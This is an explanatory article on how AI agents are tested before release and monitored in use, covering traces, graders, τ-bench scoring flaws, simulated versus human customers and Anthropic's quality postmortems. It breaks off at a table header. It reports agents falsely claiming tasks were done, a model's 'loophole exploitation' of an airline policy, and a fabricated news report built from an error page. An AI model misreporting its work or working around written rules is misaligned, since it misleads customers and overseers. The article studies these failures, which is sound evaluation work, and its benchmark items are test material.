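# Testing AI agents before release and monitoring them in use: how evaluation sets for multi-step tasks are built and graded

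## How agents are tested before release and watched afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step until it stops. The tools let it search a database, edit files, send mail or move money, so its mistakes can affect more than the text it writes, and some are hard to undo. Companies that build agents run them on prepared tasks before release and keep measuring their performance once real people use them. Software engineers tested and monitored programs long before language models existed, but agents make both harder because the same request can lead to different steps each time and an early mistake carries over into everything after it.

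Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the common terminology for monitoring as "nascent" in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The record of a single run has at least three names (trace, transcript and trajectory). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers a workable set of definitions in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

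### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers its customers. A woman writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The shop's policy allows a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days if the customer sends a photo, and anything above $50 needs approval from staff. The trace, meaning the full record of the run, might look like this:

| Step | Entry in the trace | Content |
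|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | The lamp in order 4471 came cracked; photo attached; she wants a refund |
| 2 | Order lookup: call and result | Order 4471: one lamp, $38, arrived three days ago |
| 3 | Policy lookup: call and result | Damaged goods: full refund within 30 days, photo required, staff approval above $50 |
| 4 | Refund: call and result | Order 4471, $38; request accepted |
| 5 | Agent's message to the customer | An apology, and the news that $38 is on its way to her card |

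A real trace also records times, the model version and, where the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. Five entries is short but not unrealistic. In data that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gathered from developers for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The agent's statement is step 5, the claim that the money is on its way. Its path is the tool calls in steps 2 to 4. The outcome is the state of the shop's systems when the run ends, in this case whether the database holds a $38 refund against order 4471. The outcome lies outside the trace, and the "request accepted" in step 4 is only evidence of it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent's closing message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Jiang, Lei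 and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built this rule into the simulated world where they test a customer-service agent for Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. A refund exists there only if the agent executed a valid refund action, whatever it told the customer.

The agent's statement, path and outcome can each be right or wrong regardless of the other two. If the agent skips step 4 and still writes step 5, the statement is false. If it skips step 3 and refunds the lamp anyway, the customer gets the refund the policy grants her, but only by luck, and the next customer may get one that the policy forbids. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites Cao and colleagues' term for this, "corrupt success".

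### Tasks, trials and graders

To test the agent on this case, the shop has to turn it into a task, which is a test case with a defined starting point and criteria for success. The starting point would be a copy of the database in which order 4471 exists and has no refund yet, together with the policy text and the opening complaint. The agent may ask questions, so a second language model usually plays the customer and answers them. That model should not be given facts the agent is supposed to look up, because it might reveal them. In the simulation that Jiang and colleagues built, the simulated customer isn't told whether the system lists an order as delivered until the agent says so or a card on the screen shows it.

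A trial is one attempt at a task. Model outputs vary between runs, so teams run several trials per task. For a refund agent, they may care less about the average success rate than about pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed.

What goes through the trial is never the model alone. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and runs the loop. Change the wording of the refund tool's description and the same model may behave differently. Jiang and colleagues ran into this in their own results: engineers fixed harness defects between versions of their agent, so the trend across versions reflects the harness as well as the model. (Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", the separate program that starts trials, records them and collects the scores.)

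An evaluation set is the collection of tasks, with their starting states and graders. Besides cracked lamps, a set for the shop would include a customer who writes after 45 days, one without a photo, and one whose broken table cost $400, a case the agent should hand to staff. Jiang and colleagues derive their tasks from the points in the written policy where a fact changes the correct decision. For example, two customers may both report that nothing arrived, but the order lookup returns "still on the way" for one and "delivered" for the other. An agent that gives both the same reply has not used the lookup. Jiang and colleagues' frozen set has 559 such cases.

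A grader is whatever scores a trial, and it can be program code, a language model or a person.

Code is the natural choice for grading the outcome. After the refund run, a short script can query the database and check that there is exactly one refund, for $38, against order 4471. The count matters because an agent that retries after a slow response may pay twice. Code can also check the path, such as whether the policy lookup came before the refund. Anthropic warns against prescribing the full series of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Under the rule in *CARE*, a trial passes only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing that the policy prohibits, and left the business records in the required final state. Where several routes are legitimate, the grader accepts any of them.

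For agents that write software, the usual code check is a set of software tests. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in the shop's refund program, which accepts refunds larger than the price of the item. One test requests a $60 refund on the $38 lamp and checks that it is rejected. This is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on correctly repaired code. Another test requests an ordinary $38 refund and passes both before and after a correct repair. This pass-to-pass test guards against repairs that break something else. *StatePortal* (2026) points out that a test's label depends on which two versions of the code are compared, and that the way to find it is to run the test on both, not to read the change. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which describes a benchmark of repair tasks from public software projects, applies this procedure to the human developers' repairs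 and drops any candidate task without at least one fail-to-pass test.

Teams use an LLM judge to grade qualities that a script can't check, such as whether the message in step 5 was kind or clear. The judge is a language model that reads the trace and scores it against a rubric of written criteria. The sample rubric for a refund task in Anthropic's guide includes whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The judge may score the same trace differently a second time, so Anthropic advises teams to calibrate it against human experts and to let it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing.

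Human evaluation remains the reference for all of this, although it is slow and expensive. Despite the talk of automation, Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the production agents in their data depended primarily on it.

When a task has several graders, someone must decide how to combine their results. The shop could require every check to pass, or it could add up weighted scores so that a run with a correct refund and a curt message still earns most of the points. *CARE* leaves politeness and language quality out of the pass mark and covers them in a separate inspection, so that a fluent reply cannot make up for a wrong action.

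### Four ways to run the agent

Offline evaluation means running the agent on prepared tasks, with no real user depending on the result. The team writes or selects the inputs and writes the success criteria, so it knows what a correct result looks like. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the team loses some computing time and resets the database. The test sets can be small. According to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), many contain a hundred or more examples, which teams choose to cover core features, past bugs and known awkward cases.

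Online monitoring means measuring the agent's behaviour on live traffic. Rao and colleagues define it broadly, as any measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. The inputs are whatever customers send, including requests the shop didn't anticipate. The shop can check its database to see whether the agent gave a refund, but it usually has no correct answer to compare this with, because nobody wrote down beforehand whether this customer, with this photo, should get one. If the agent got it wrong, the customer or the shop has already lost money by the time anyone measures the error.

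To count failures without an answer key, Jiang and colleagues have a separate frontier model screen live conversations, analyse the suspicious ones against the policy and submit each verdict to an independent review. Conversations judged "inconclusive" count as neither failures nor passes. The share of confirmed failures among all conversations is therefore a lower bound on the true failure rate, provided the confirmations are correct.

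In an A/B test, the operator splits live traffic between the current agent and a candidate over the same period, then compares the outcomes for the two groups of users. The inputs are again real and the correct answer for each conversation is still unknown, but the operator doesn't need it if both groups produce something countable, such as ratings or repeat complaints. The drawbacks are that some users get the worse agent and that the results are less reliable when few users respond. Jiang and colleagues split traffic between their own model and the commercial one it was meant to replace, and compared the share of four- and five-star ratings. In October 2026 their latest version was 1.73 percentage points ahead. The p-value was 0.47, meaning that two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large in nearly half of such comparisons, so Jiang and colleagues describe the result as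 parity.

Shadow deployment tests a new agent on real requests without exposing users to its errors. The candidate runs beside the live agent and receives a copy of each request, but users get only the live agent's response. The operator pays for the extra computing. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes this arrangement for models in general, mainly as a way to find configuration errors and compare speed and error rates. The operator can log the candidate's responses or discard them. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* also calls for collecting both sets of responses and comparing them. The live agent's response serves as a reference, though it may be wrong.

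Running a shadow copy is harder with an agent than with a model that returns a single answer. If the shadow copy of the refund agent called the real refund tool, the customer would get $76, so the shop has to give it read-only tools or tools that simulate writes. Once the shadow copy asks a question that the live agent did not ask, no customer is there to answer it, so the two runs diverge after a few steps.

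### What monitoring records

Some of what an operator records is ordinary engineering data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is a shared format for these records that was still under development in 2026. It has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and by which providers charge) and the type of error if an operation fails. The text of the messages is optional, and an operator who leaves it out, perhaps for privacy, will know how long the refund took and what it cost but not what the agent told the customer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exports similar data: running counts of tokens, cost and sessions, and an entry for each prompt, failed request and tool result.

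To measure quality, operators need other signals, such as thumbs-down clicks and complaints from users. Few users give this feedback, mostly about severe problems, and they rarely explain what went wrong, so operators also use judge scores on a sample of traces. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a scheduled job that runs about every ten minutes. The job selects live traces that match a filter, such as runs longer than two seconds, has an evaluation service score them, and writes the scores to a dashboard. Because every judgment costs money, the operator sets the percentage of traffic to sample and a cap on the number of traces.

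For the lamp, the record might show five steps, nine seconds, two cents, no errors and no rating. A refund on somebody else's order could produce the same record as a correct one, because the error field only shows whether an operation broke down, not whether the agent chose the wrong operation or left one out.

Advani calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts it. Advani examined 9,876 published runs from a benchmark of simulated customer service and sorted the failed ones by their closing messages. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could also check the state of the system. They made up about 6% of all runs. A pattern-matching script assigned the labels, and a person who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5%, so the figures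 seem roughly right even if some individual labels are wrong. Judges did poorly at spotting false successes, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

The fault can also start in a tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with responses that have a success code and the right format but contain a wrong number. If the order lookup returned $83 for the lamp instead of $38, the agent could carry out every later step correctly but with the wrong price.

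An agent can also work on the wrong thing. In a real conversation that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, a customer in Saudi Arabia said that an order they had paid for was never confirmed, and named the merchant. The agent looked up an older order from a different merchant and reported that it had arrived. The customer corrected it and the agent acknowledged the correction, but the next card on the screen showed the old order again. The customer ended up with a human specialist before anyone had checked the right order. The lookups worked each time, but they retrieved the wrong order. The software that kept supplying the old order number may be partly to blame.

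*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a stranger case from a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. A logging bug stored an error page where the agent expected news, and the model turned it into a fluent report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. No automatic check flagged the error. Over eight weeks, Wu counted 22 such incidents that the automatic checks had missed at first, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. The count excludes failures that the checks caught immediately, so the figure shows who eventually noticed the missed ones but does not measure how often monitoring works.

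### Tests of new abilities and regression tests

Offline tests check both whether an agent has gained a new ability and whether it has kept the ones it had. If the shop wants its agent to handle partial refunds on mixed orders, it writes tasks for that before the agent is any good at them, and expects a low pass rate at first. Once the agent handles partial refunds reliably, those tasks become regression tests, which check that the agent can still do what it could do before. Anthropic expects pass rates close to 100% on regression tests, so any drop is a sign that something broke.

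Teams run regression tests whenever they change the model, the instructions or a tool, and some let the results block a release automatically. Langfuse's *Evaluation Overview* describes this option for its own testing software. The same benchmark may be run hundreds of times. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 past runs of one benchmark, all from a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, and found that 200 well-chosen questions, 38.5% of the full set, reproduced the full score to within about one percentage point on average.

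New regression tests often come from live use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) assigns known kinds of failure to offline tests and new ones to monitoring, and hamel.dev recommends adding examples of each newly discovered failure to the offline set. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong lamp, that conversation can become a task, with two similar orders in the starting database and a check that the refund went to the right one. Tasks can also become outdated when the policy changes. If the shop raises its approval limit from $50 to $80, an agent that correctly follows the new policy will fail an old task that requires it to pass a $60 refund to staff. Jiang and colleagues regenerate their whole test from the current policy whenever it changes, and they do not treat scores from before and after as a controlled comparison.

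## τ-bench: customer-service tasks on a database that can be reset

The refund test for the invented lamp shop follows the design of a real benchmark, τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench", for tool, agent and user). Since June 2024, developers have used τ-bench to test customer-service agents for a fictional airline and a fictional online retailer. The agent has a written policy and tools, and it talks to a simulated customer who follows an instruction the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the next trial starts from a fresh copy of the database.

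### One task from start to finish

In one airline task, the simulated customer has instructions to play the user mia_li_2017, who wants to change her latest booking to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change the booking, she wants the agent to cancel it and make a new one.

The agent never sees this instruction. Its policy gives the current time, 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024, and forbids modifying a basic economy ticket or cancelling one more than 24 hours after purchase. The agent therefore has to look up the booking, which is a basic economy ticket bought at 6 p.m. the day before. The agent can't change the ticket, but because it is only 21 hours old, the agent may cancel it and book the flight to San Francisco.

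In the correct end state, the old booking is cancelled and a new one exists. An agent that changes the flight directly leaves one modified booking, an agent that refuses leaves the database as it was, and an agent that cancels without rebooking leaves the customer without a flight. A program can detect all three failures from the database alone, without reading the conversation.

Whoever writes a task also writes down the correct actions, which produce the goal state when run on the database. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rule for a pass: the final database must be identical to the goal state, and the agent's replies must contain any information the task requires, such as a price. The program checks the replies by searching for the exact text. Lookups don't change the database, so the agent can make any number of them in any order.

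### Versions and scores

The original benchmark had 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues released in June 2025, added technical support for mobile phones. In these tasks the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk them through checking and changing settings on their own phone. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announced the next version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It added live voice calls and banking tasks whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. The four text domains have 375 tasks in total, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026).

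Current models do much better on the older domains than earlier models did. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated these domains into Japanese, repaired faulty tasks and tested 18 models in October 2026. It also tested some of the models on the English original, with only the scoring corrected. The scores are percentages averaged over three trials per task.

| Model | Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
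|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Japanese | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | English | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |

A newer variant, in which the model has to build the service agent itself, leaves more room for improvement. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a company's records, a client with requirements and an existing codebase, then tests the resulting service agent on simulated customers. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of these simulations, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution by experts.

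Public tasks can also leak into the agents tested on them. In December 2025, Princeton University's HAL leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test, as HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports.

### What a reset makes possible

Because every trial starts from the same database, a team can run Mia's request eight times and count how many times the agent gets it right. It can also give two versions of an agent the same tasks, so neither scores higher just because its customers were easier.

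In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this to test a safeguard. Before any step that changes the database, their software reminds the agent of the relevant rules and makes it ask the customer for confirmation. It also trims old material from the conversation. On the airline tasks, the safeguard raised the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking, an open-weight model, from 49.3% to 63.3%.

Cuadron and colleagues also used known correct solutions to measure which departures from them matter. They compared the number of database changes and lookups in each run with the numbers in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Some of this difference follows from the grading rule, since an extra booking alters the database and an extra lookup doesn't.

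None of this is possible with live traffic. The customer with the cracked lamp writes once, and after the agent answers, her order has a refund recorded on it. The operator can't restore the original situation to see whether the agent would do the same again or whether the next version would do better. Even in τ-bench, the reset is incomplete. The simulated customer is a language model and words its messages differently each time, so two trials that start from the same database and instruction have different conversations.

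### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials are what make it possible to measure consistency. Suppose a team runs a task n times and c of the trials succeed. From these it can estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, for any k up to n:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{C(c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

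C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of all groups of k trials that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. The team computes both for each task and averages each over the tasks.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials and k = 3, there are 56 possible groups of three trials. Only two trials failed, so every group includes at least one success and pass@3 is 1 − 0/56 = 1.00. Twenty of the groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36.

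Six successes in eight trials is a rate of 75%, and 0.75 cubed is 0.42, the figure Anthropic gives for an agent with a 75% success rate. The estimate from these eight trials is 0.36 instead because 0.42 assumes that the true rate is known. An agent with a true rate of 75% will sometimes succeed seven times out of eight, which gives an estimate of 0.63, and sometimes five times, which gives 0.18. Over many batches of eight trials, the estimates average 0.42. Cubing the observed rate for each batch would give a figure that is too high on average.

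Two agents can both succeed in 75% of trials overall even if one has a 75% chance of solving each task and the other always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Divided | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two agents need different fixes. The divided agent lacks some ability, so its developers can list the tasks it never solves and look for what they have in common. The erratic agent can do every task, so its developers would compare a good run with a bad run of the same task and find where the two runs diverge.

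If each task appears only once in live traffic, both agents fail a quarter of their customers, and the operator cannot tell the agents apart. Grouping similar requests might show whether the failures cluster, but someone has to decide which requests count as the same task.

### Errors in the grading

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks without doing anything. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation at once also leaves it unchanged, and passes if the task doesn't require the agent to say anything specific. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An airline score of 50% is therefore only 12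 points better than doing nothing. Measuring consistency doesn't reveal the problem, because the do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time and its pass^k is 38% for every k. Checking whether the agent looked up the ticket before refusing would catch the do-nothing agent.

Yano and colleagues found that missing output could inflate scores in another way. The benchmark's software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the trial out of the average if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline trials with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. Its score fell to 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted empty and malformed replies as failures. The correction made little difference for the strongest models.

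The annotated solutions also contained errors that lowered scores. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every task and estimated that the errors had capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail tasks. In one airline task, the annotated solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task.

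In other tasks, the result depended on chance because the instructions were incomplete. Some told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file, and the program accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. They rewrote these and listed every legitimate outcome or order of steps as correct where there were several.

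On the corrected airline tasks, without the safeguard, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, putting GPT-5 ahead. With 50 tasks and three runs, the gaps of six or seven points between the models could easily be chance, but GPT-5's rise of 33.6 points could not. Some of that rise may come from clearer instructions that made the tasks easier, and the rest from repaired solutions.

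Sierra adopted many of these corrections in τ³-bench. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a curated subset that the leaderboard now uses for its main results. Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In one, the annotated solution included a seven-and-a-half-hour journey for a customer who would accept at most three hours. To find invalid tasks, they ran GLM-5.2 three times on every task and inspected those it failed at least twice. Anthropic similarly advises that a task is probably broken if a strong model fails it in every one of many trials. Inspecting failures is less likely to find bad behavior that the grader accepts, such as the do-nothing agent's, than correct behavior that the grader rejects.

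Auditors sometimes disagree about what the policy allows, and an agent can't satisfy both readings. Cuadron and colleagues marked a retail solution as wrong because it exchanged an item for an identical one, which they took the policy to forbid. Yano and colleagues found three tasks that required the agent to refuse such an exchange, judged that the policy had no rule against it, and changed the tasks to allow it. The two groups may have worked from different versions of the policy.

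The best-known disputed case involves Claude Opus 4.5 and another basic economy ticket. A distressed customer wanted to move a flight by two days, and the annotated solution was to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the model's reasoning. The policy barred changes to basic economy flights, but it let every passenger change cabin class and allowed flight changes in the higher classes. The model planned to upgrade the ticket first and then move the flight. The benchmark marked this as a failure, although the plan broke no written rule and would only have cost the customer more.

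Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in the announcement. But the model's system card, a technical report published with the announcement, described the behavior as "loophole exploitation" and reported that the model found two such loopholes, which lowered its scores, according to the passages thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that no route to a modification was allowed. Cuadron and colleagues seem to have read the original policy as the model did, since in their notes on a similar task the agent upgrades a basic economy ticket first.

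Whether the model's solution was better depends on what the airline wanted, which the policy didn't make clear. If the airline only wanted to be paid for flexibility, the upgrade serves everyone. If it wanted basic economy passengers to keep their flights, the model got around the rule. Comparison with a single goal state can't settle this, so the task's writer has to decide it beforehand.

### Simulated customers and real people

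Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of trials when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

A simulated customer can also spoil a trial by not following its instruction. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to attribute failed trials to the customer or the agent. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 63 of 342 trials of the Japanese retail tasks failed. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent, but all 63 count against the agent in its score.

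Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 original tasks, with three people per task. They used the same GPT-5.2 agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 user simulators.

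The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing him typed only a name and a ZIP code, the lookup failed, and the person couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it answered in full sentences, and the agent finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of the messages from people had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often, and people were more likely to complain or accuse the agent when something went wrong.

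Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator, GPT-5-mini, behave more like a person by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and became less like them overall.

Participants also judged whether the agent had completed their task, and they often disagreed with the database check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The participants could have been wrong, because they couldn't compare the final database with the annotated one, so an agent that wrongly claimed to have finished could convince them. A correct refusal may also feel like a failure to the customer. But Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, with their faulty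 solutions, so some of the agent's recorded failures were probably errors in the benchmark.

Seshadri and colleagues had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria talk to a GPT-4o agent. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. The agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers. It was 45.2% with the American participants.

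That difference is small because larger ones in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks that had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Five runs measure difficulty only roughly, and tasks picked for an extreme result usually look less extreme when tried again, so the first gap is probably exaggerated, though the second is harder to explain this way.

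The agent also served some groups worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A benchmark with one simulated customer produces a single success rate, so it can't reveal these gaps.

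The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Human customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations by misunderstanding instructions or carrying out only part of them. A team that studies only simulated failures would spend its time on the agent's execution errors and see less of how the agent handles confused customers.

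It is unclear how much these problems affect comparisons between agents. Real customers may lower every agent's score by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Both studies tested only one agent with human participants, so neither can confirm this. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds.

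## Claude Code and OpenAI's long-running model: failures that appeared in use

Live use has no fixed starting point, unlike a trial on τ-bench. Users return to sessions they opened days ago, and a router picks the server that answers them. In August 2025 and again in spring 2026, the quality of Anthropic's products fell for many users, but the company's tests showed little sign of it. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of one of its models, which had acted in ways that no existing test had revealed.

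### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces the first decline to the software that runs the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, so a fault can affect one route without affecting the others.

The first bug began on August 5. A router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, and these servers gave worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share never rose above 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below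 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The second bug, which began on August 25, was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A question asked in English might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

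The third bug appeared when Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws at random from the likely ones. Anthropic found the likely ones with a fast approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this. In August 2025 the engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault also depended on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

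Anthropic did not report what share of traffic the second and third bugs affected. For the first, it reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A bug that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users, because each user sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong kind of server, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. Real requests weren't independent, because after one request went to a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. As a result, some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed no problem.

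Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes first to a small "canary" group. The evaluations still didn't pick up what users were reporting. Anthropic attributes this to noisy scores and to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a stray character may see the program fail and correct it. The task then passes, though a user would notice that it took twice as long. The evaluations also didn't run continuously on the production systems, and a test sent to a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error.

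Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month. The symptoms differed by model and platform, so the reports pointed to no single cause. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the traces that would have shown the faults.

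Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### How an average hides a partial fault

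Such faults are hard to see even for an operator who grades live runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs until a fault lowers success to 60% in 5% of the traffic. The average success rate falls by one point, to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of graded runs needed in each of two periods, before and after, to detect a change of size d in a success rate p:

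$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 16 comes from the usual requirement of an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level. To meet it, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The gap between two observed rates has a standard error of about √(2p(1−p)/n), so solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.01, the rule gives 16 × 0.16 / 0.0001 = 25,600 graded runs per period. If the operator looks only at the affected slice, d is 0.20 and the rule gives 64 runs, or about 80 after allowing for the larger variance at 60%. At five minutes per run, one person would need about 2,100 hours to grade 25,600 runs and a little over five hours to grade 64.

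The required number grows with the inverse square of the slice's share. The table assumes a 20-point drop within the slice throughout, since Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the answers were. It includes the two shares that Anthropic reported for the routing bug.

| Share of traffic affected | Fall in the average | Graded runs per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 point | 25,600 |
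| 16% | 3.2 points | 2,500 |
| 100% | 20 points | 64 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that runs are independent. If an LLM judge is right 90% of the time about both successes and failures, the one-point fall shrinks to 0.8 points in the judge's scores, and the operator needs about 48,000 runs. When a fault repeatedly affects the same people, 25,600 runs from a few hundred users contain less information than the same number from different users.

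Operators seldom know in advance which slice to look at. They could divide the traffic into 20 slices of 5% each and compare each slice with its own past, but 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level produce one false alarm per period on average. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of these raises the requirement to about 120 runs per slice, or 2,400 in total, which is still less than a tenth of 25,600. This method works only if one of the slices matches the fault, so the records have to include the property that distinguishes the affected runs, such as the type of server.

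Overlapping faults also make comparisons over time harder. Comparing the last days of August 2025 with the middle of the month would have meant using a baseline that already contained the routing bug. If one fault ends as another begins, the average may hardly change, even though different users are affected.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a second decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products, to three changes in the harness and its settings. Customers who used the models directly through the API weren't affected.

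| Change | In effect | Models | What tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
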